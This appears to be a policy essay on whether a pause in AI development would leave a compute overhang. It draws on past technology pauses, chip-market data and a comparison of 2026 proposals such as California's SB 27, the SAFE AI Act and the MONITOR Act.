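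The new element in 2026 was software that ran on GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt an existing factoring program, and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. The run used up to 2,048 GPUs, which could have supplied 56 GPU-years in ten days, so on average only about half of them were in use.

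Accounts of Lu's method changed. A day after the announcement, Hall wrote in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but mentioned conflicting reports about Cognition's coding agent, Devin. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, now attributes the record to an AI-assisted adaptation to GPUs that took about 13.5 GPU-years.

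These figures allow a rough estimate of what the GPUs contributed. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Hall that the 862-bit number should be about three times as costly to factor as the 829-bit one. That would be 8,100 core-years with the old software and processors:

8,100 core-years ÷ 13.5 GPU-years = 600

One GPU therefore did the work of about 600 cores. We get almost the same ratio for the 896-bit number if we use the standard formula for the sieve's running time to estimate how much harder it was. The gain required both the chips and the programming, so it counts as input-driven under the earlier rule for choosing a boundary.

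No outside restriction caused the pause in factoring records before 2026. A new record is set only when somebody with enough computers decides to attempt one. The pause was not unusually long, either. According to *Integer factorization records*, the record rose from 663 bits in 2005 to 768 bits in 2009, then did not change for ten years, until a team factored a 795-bit number in 2019.

Whether the burst restored the old trend depends on which years define it. The table extends three earlier growth rates, starting from 829 bits in February 2020. The first is Grace's figure of 5.5 digits a year, converted to bits.

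| Earlier trend | Growth per year | Expected record in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's two decades | 18 bits | About 950 bits |
| 2005 to 2020 | 11 bits | About 900 bits |
| 2009 to 2020 | 6 bits | About 870 bits |

The actual record of 896 bits is well below the first of these, almost equal to the second and above the third. An analyst could therefore honestly report that the recovery failed, was complete or overshot, depending on which one they used for comparison.

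Like the success of AlexNet, this was an overhang in the older sense, but the missing piece was more modest. People already knew the method and had good software for it, but not a version for GPUs. Writing one takes a lot of skilled programming and brings little commercial reward, and AI agents made that work much cheaper. Existing hardware may be able to factor still larger numbers. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one. That would be 900 GPU-years, or more than five months on 2,048 GPUs, though the estimate ignores limits on memory and other practical difficulties. Lu's next success, in November 2026, was with an 895-bit number, one bit short of the record.

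### Few real tests

| Case | Did an outside event cause the pause? | Had the input advanced? | Did the old trend return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Yes at first (war), then lack of access to jet engines | Yes | Not quite, and growth soon stalled |
| Optical fibres | No | Not the cause of the recovery | Yes |
| Particle accelerators | No | Not the cause of the recovery | Growth resumed with each new design |
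| Alcohol in the US | Yes (ban) | Probably | Unknown, no cost data |
| Nuclear power in the US | Yes (regulation), still in force | Probably little | Not yet tested |
| US warships | Yes (treaties), though incomplete | Yes | Unclear, because war raised spending |
| Neural networks | No | Yes | No earlier trend to compare |
| Factoring | No | Yes | Depends on the years chosen |

The land speed record is the only case in which the pause had an outside cause and later ended, the data are usable, and spending didn't change enormously. Even there, the war accounts for only part of the delay. Suppose overhang follows half of all exogenous pauses. A search that includes one such pause would then find no overhang half the time, and a search that includes three would find none one time in eight. Hundreds of graphs without an exogenous pause don't change these odds. Heninger's survey is therefore good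 evidence that technologies seldom go through an exogenous pause that later ends completely, but weak evidence about what follows one.

The evidence against overhang could be stronger than this count suggests. Heninger first looked for the growth pattern that overhang predicts, and investigated a pause's cause only when he found that pattern. Some of the many pauses that ended in ordinary or slower growth may also have had outside causes, and each of those would be evidence against overhang. The survey doesn't count them.

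A better search would start from wars, embargoes and bans, list the technologies they interrupted, and record what happened to each one, whatever the shape of its graph. One reader also suggested looking at expired patents. When the patent on an important input expires and the input's price drops, the technologies that use it get a sudden improvement in that input without any ban. Their response would show how quickly people can take advantage of the improvement.

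Anyone doing the search would also have to record how much of each technology's progress normally comes from its input. Another reader expected most technologies to show no overhang because their progress is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute. If that is right, even many exogenous pauses with no burst of progress afterward would be weak evidence about a technology that depends heavily on its input.

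## Whether a pause in AI development would leave an overhang

With so few past cases, people have to judge the chance of an overhang in AI from how the industry works now. The argument for an overhang has four premises: chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause, developers can quickly switch those chips to training, their existing methods still work in much larger training runs, and the pause ends completely, with money and researchers coming back. If any of these premises is false, the burst of progress after the pause will be smaller, later or absent.

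### Who would keep buying the chips

In his survey for AI Impacts, Heninger suspected that a pause would take customers away from the companies that make the input. When he wrote in 2023, AI was already one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPUs. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a ban on them would not have slowed engine makers.

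In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in reported revenue, or 93%. Everything else the company sells brought in $8.2 billion. This is less than its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, so without data centres Nvidia could not pay for its present research on new chips.

The main buyers of an input can change, as they did for polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar panels. Chipmakers bought most of it until about 2000. If a law had stopped all solar manufacturing in the 1980s and 1990s, most of the fall in polysilicon's price would probably have happened anyway, and solar firms would have come back to much cheaper silicon. Solar firms are now the main buyers. If solar manufacturing halted today, a glut of silicon would lower the price for a while, but silicon makers would have little reason to build better plants. The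 main use of GPUs has changed in the same way, from video games to AI.

But most data-centre chips don't train new leading models. Epoch AI estimates that even the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. They use part of it to serve customers, and Google and Meta also run large recommender systems, which determine what their users see. A ban on training leading models would therefore remove well under half of the demand for chips, unless new purchases are much more concentrated than the existing stock.

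Demand for running models is also growing fast. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, explains in his May 2026 essay that a single request can now keep an AI agent working for minutes or hours. A software engineer running several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

Chipmakers have made commitments too. Nvidia's rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The goods Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at that rate. Suppliers might agree to cancel some orders, but a reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* expected existing commitments to delay any cut in chip research by a few years. In the same discussion, the essay's writer asked what would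 happen if the pause lasted ten years.

Buyers may also lose interest if they expect no better models. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues against restricting who may use new models. He says that developers earn their best margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred or so companies that a government might approve. A ban on training, by contrast, would leave existing models on sale everywhere, though competition would gradually reduce the profit on them.

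A rough calculation shows how much lost demand matters. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so purchases that year were twice the stock at the start of the year. Suppose the stock would have kept tripling every year for five years, and that a pause cuts purchases, relative to the stock buyers already have, by a fixed proportion.

| Purchases lost | Yearly growth of the stock | Growth over five years | Share of normal growth, on a logarithmic scale |
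|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 243-fold | 100% |
| 25% | 2.5-fold | 98-fold | 83% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 32-fold | 63% |
| 90% | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 17% |

Heninger's objection is decisive only if a pause removes nearly all demand, as a ban on using AI might. A ban on large training runs would probably leave most of the growth in place. Chipmakers with less money would also improve their chips more slowly, which supports his objection but is left out of the table.

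### Turning the chips to training

Newman points to two other reserves besides the gaming chips and digital text that AI drew on after 2022. Factories could switch from other products to AI chips, and most office work was already done on computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. But the supply of factories to convert is running out. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027.

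A pause that began now would therefore start with no stock of idle chips. Any overhang would consist of chips made during the pause, and most of those would be in use by paying customers. The reply to Heninger relies on demand from these customers to keep the factories running, but the same demand would leave few chips idle.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause, because the shortage showed how many bottlenecks developers face even without one. Manufacturers who expand cautiously in a boom would presumably be more cautious after losing customers. A reader drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if developers are short of chips today, three more years of chip production would let them do a great deal that they can't do now.

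Owners can reassign chips, which strengthens the reader's point. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre for its own models, could not make use of it, and was handing it over to its competitor Anthropic when Newman wrote. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses only about half of Google's compute, so Google could roughly double DeepMind's supply by turning away other users. Even if construction delays slow the growth of a laboratory's total compute, Epoch AI expects that the laboratory could keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share.

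Taking chips from customers costs money, but not a prohibitive amount. If a company moves 100,000 chips to training for 90 days, it gives up 216 million chip-hours, or about $650 million in sales at $3 an hour. By comparison, Newman puts the cost of developing a leading model at several billion dollars. A government could go further and pool its country's chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that by the end of 2027, a unified American project with pooled chips and new spending could do a training run as large as one an earlier analysis had considered for the end of the decade.

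A long pause could make the stock of chips less suitable for training large models. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* on the AI Impacts blog estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train and only about 8 to run. The training GPUs had to exchange results constantly, but each group of 8 running the model could be anywhere. If nobody could train large models for several years, builders might put up many small data centres near customers, with cheap connections between them and chips specialised for running models. Governments could also require such specialisation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes converting existing chips so that they can only run models. Converted chips would add nothing to an overhang unless somebody could reverse the conversion.

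### Whether existing methods would work at a larger scale

Algorithmic gains that increase with scale support this premise, because they make existing methods more valuable as compute grows. Epoch AI notes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale.

Against this, Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Cruxes for overhang* that developers learn from each step up in scale. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the same developer had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. He also asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had spent the same compute on a model in 2018. It would probably have been much weaker. The Transformer already existed, but developers did not yet have instruction training or the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. A developer who had gone straight to 10²⁴ FLOP with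 Kaplan's earlier rule would have wasted most of that compute, and small experiments would have given little warning.

Data could be a harder limit to overcome. In the five-year example where compute stays on trend, the largest possible training run grows 1,160-fold. Under the Chinchilla rule, data should grow with the square root of compute, or about 34-fold, so a developer who had used 10 trillion tokens would need 340 trillion. Newman lists digital text among the reserves that may run out in the next few years. Models can generate some of their own training data, and customers' use of existing models during the pause would supply more, but the new data would have to be good enough to replace human writing.

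Developers don't have to make the whole jump in one training run. A 1,160-fold increase is about three tenfold steps. If each step took six months, including time to fix problems, developers would finish in a year and a half. That is slower than an immediate jump but more than three times as fast as the earlier trend, which would take five years.

Products built around the models might also be ready. A reader of Heninger's survey on the online forum LessWrong imagined companies spending a pause on shared robot software, realistic simulations for testing, and services that combine many smaller models. More capable models could then be used in factories almost as soon as they existed. This would speed up AI's effect on the world even if training took longer than expected.

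### Whether the pause would end, and who would come back

Heninger's broadest objection is that governments seldom lift restrictions completely. Legislators have more reason to pass new rules when something goes wrong than to repeal old ones. The coalition that won a temporary ban will still exist when the ban is due to expire, and it will then be defending the status quo against an industry with less money and influence.

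His example is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences announced a temporary halt to all such experiments because some might be hazardous. Scientists met the next year at the Asilomar Conference, where they prohibited certain kinds of experiment and made recommendations for the rest. Strict guidelines replaced the general halt. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but AI Impacts reports that the rules remain stricter than before 1974.

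The case can also support the view that a pause would leave an overhang. Most of the research resumed after about a year, and genetic engineering became a large industry. Permanent rules on the most dangerous experiments didn't prevent rapid progress elsewhere. An AI pause that ended in safety tests for new models might likewise leave developers free to use most of the compute they had accumulated.

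Stein-Perlman lists several ways a limit on training could end abruptly. The government might let it expire, or repeal it after a "Sputnik moment", when a rival country's success alarms the public. A court might find it illegal, or developers might evade it by moving abroad. AI Impacts points out that if the limit holds, overhang doesn't matter, because nobody can use it. But chips can keep accumulating while a limit holds for decades. So if Heninger is right, a burst is less likely, but would be larger if it came.

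A national pause is the kind most likely to end quickly, because its supporters want it to. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. They think China would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because it relies partly on American models and algorithms. They count on the United States to speed up again if China is about to pull ahead. At the growth rate in the five-year example, available compute would grow only about fourfold during such a short pause.

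An international agreement could last for years or decades, letting far more unused compute build up. Lifland and colleagues call this compute "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast progress if the agreement dissolved. *AI 2040* includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against this. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are a reason for concern. They broke down as their members prepared for war, and governments that abandoned an AI treaty in similar circumstances would not relax the rules cautiously.

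Heninger also expects a pause to dispel the hype that attracts investors and researchers to a new technology. Venture capital might return quickly, but students would have chosen other careers and experienced people would have left. His argument fits technologies that don't yet make money. Today's models have many paying customers, so their developers would still have income during a pause in training. One reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* thought a pause would keep newcomers out only if it lasted five years or more and people around the world expected it to continue. Another thought a pause might even attract newcomers, because they could catch up while the leaders stood still.

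### What each kind of policy would hold back

These answers depend on which source of progress a policy stops. The essay *We're not ready* warns that campaigners who ask for a full pause might instead get a temporary ban on large training runs, with no limits on algorithms, post-training or chip production. Progress after the "unpause" might then be extraordinarily fast, and the international race more intense. All four premises are most likely to hold under such a policy, because chips keep selling, researchers keep their jobs, and developers can test many new methods on smaller models.

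A 2025 treaty proposal would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, which would prevent part of the overhang. Better chips would still accumulate unless the treaty's members also limited chip production or kept the chips under control.

A cap on chips or data centres works differently because it limits the input itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Under OpenAI's projected spending, the model predicts that AI that succeeds 80% of the time at month-long tasks will arrive seven years later than it would if compute kept growing at its earlier pace. The model assumes that AI cannot accelerate its own research on fixed hardware, so it may overstate the delay.

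American export controls already cap China's supply of chips. Newman writes that the controls leave China with too few data centres either to train leading models or to use AI as intensively as Americans do. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer. If the controls ended, Chinese developers would have money and ideas but no large stock of unused chips, so they would have to compete with other buyers for new ones.

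Several proposals from 2026 limit how much compute a company may spend on AI research. The simplest option from Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. They regard it as a stopgap, because it would stop training and research at once while chips kept accumulating, which could leave a large overhang. Their next option reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish. The remaining 5% is for improving models, and they assume that discoveries from the safety research would improve models as much as another 5% of compute would.

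Suppose a company had spent half of its compute on improving models, and the rule cuts that effective share to 10%. If its total stock of compute triples every year, the company is back to its old amount of research compute after about a year and a half, and progress continues from there. When the rule ends, the company can increase that compute fivefold at once, whether the rule lasted three years or ten. With a cap in FLOP, by contrast, the possible jump grows with every year the cap stays in force.

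*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill of December 2026 that takes this approach. From April 2027, the bill would limit the percentage of compute that the largest developers may use for research into leading models, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also bar them from using a new model to automate their own research for a set period after finishing it. This second rule would slow algorithmic progress in particular. If it ended suddenly, the developers could immediately use their newest models for research, so the stored gain would be roughly the progress made during that period.

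The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also favours moving resources when automated AI research passes a threshold. Its scheme would give companies incentives to shift compute and staff into running models, building applications or making research automation safer. IFP notes that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Chip sales would probably continue, since more of the chips would go to customers.

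A limit on how fast AI capabilities grow restricts the result but lets developers decide how to reach it. The SAFE AI Act is the main federal example. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a bill for safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency power to stop dangerous models. The discussion draft that followed would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The California bill might include similar speed limits, and even absolute limits, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

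A speed limit doesn't directly stop progress in hardware or algorithms. Chips accumulate, and so do methods that developers have found but aren't yet allowed to use. If the government allowed half the normal pace for five years and then dropped the limit, developers could have up to two and a half years of progress ready to release. If it kept the limit, they could use the surplus in other ways. Lifland and colleagues hope that companies under a limit on risk would agree to use safer algorithms even if these took ten times as much compute, and a company with a large surplus could have enough compute to do so.

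The MONITOR Act, introduced in the US Senate, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Developers could still train unreleased models and learn from them. *Cruxes for overhang* also distinguishes between stopping training and stopping deployment. If the approval rule ended suddenly, the public could gain access to much more capable models at once, but the capabilities developers already had would not jump.

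| Policy | Example | What it holds back | What could become available at once when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on large training runs only | The partial pause that campaigners might get | Compute per training run | Stored chips, and methods that need large runs |
| Limit on training runs and research | 2025 treaty proposal | Compute per training run and algorithms | Stored chips |
| Cap on chips | Export controls on China | Compute, and indirectly algorithms | Little, until chips arrive |
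| All compute to customers | Stopgap from Lifland and colleagues | Training and algorithms | Stored chips |
| Limited share for research | California's SB 27 | Training and algorithms, in part | A fixed multiple of research compute |
| Limit on the pace of capability growth | SAFE AI Act draft | Use of both sources together | Stored chips and unused methods |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Public access | Unreleased models |

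### Whether a pause would be worse than none

*Cruxes for overhang* separates the size of an overhang from the harm it does. Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is for two years of progress to be spread over two years than to arrive all at once after a two-year pause. The answer depends on how much safety researchers learn from powerful models and on whether society adapts better to steady change. He considers the time just before AI becomes dangerous the most valuable, because researchers then have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what they face.

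His article also gives a reason to expect that progress would not fully return to its old trend after a pause. Progress in AI produces more progress, because better models help with research, earn revenue, attract staff and generate data. A pause would interrupt all of this. Alarming new capabilities could also slow progress by provoking restrictions, but AI Impacts judges the overall feedback to be positive.

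A simple model shows when the timing could do harm. Suppose that dangerous AI is *D* years of normal progress away and a pause lasts *T* years. Afterwards developers immediately recover a share *s* of the progress they missed and then continue at the old pace. If the jump doesn't take them all the way to dangerous AI, it arrives after:

D + (1 − s) × T years

In the five-year example with compute on trend, *s* is 56%, so the jump covers 2.8 years of progress. The last two columns show how much time researchers have with models from the last year of progress before dangerous AI.

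| Dangerous AI without a pause | Dangerous AI with a pause | Final stage without a pause | Final stage with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Year 5 | 1 year | None |
| Year 3 | Year 5.2 | 1 year | 0.2 years |
| Year 6 | Year 8.2 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Year 10 | Year 12.2 | 1 year | 1 year |

If dangerous AI is at least 3.8 years away, the jump ends before the final stage begins, so the pause adds 2.2 years without shortening the stage researchers value most. If dangerous AI is closer, researchers gain more time overall but lose some or all of the final stage. In the first row, a pause is worse than no pause only if the lost year of the final stage would have been worth more than three extra years with today's models.

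*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that people should be slow to assume so, because that means assuming that a side effect of the pause outweighs its direct effect. A pause is most obviously useful when dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended, which is also when the table shows the greatest loss. The essay adds that nobody knows in advance which level of capability is dangerous. It also argues that developers probably could not use up an overhang within months, because lower demand would have held back chips, algorithms, staffing and supporting software.

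One reader of the essay accepts this reasoning for a complete pause but expects governments to restrict only the largest training runs while nearly everything else continues, which would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. Another objection is that researchers kept from training larger language models, which express much of their reasoning in ordinary words, might turn to designs that are harder to supervise. The reader who raised it added that laboratories might instead spend the pause building better systems around existing models, which would be a benefit because people can still largely follow those models' reasoning.

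The arrival date of dangerous AI matters as much as any of this. In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project had median forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, and the group has since moved them earlier. Members disagreed about whether to start restricting progress aggressively at once, but agreed on doing so by the time companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI. Lifland and colleagues reason that time is more valuable at that stage, partly because the models could then help with safety research. Stein-Perlman joined them in supporting the California bill, which slows research without stopping it.
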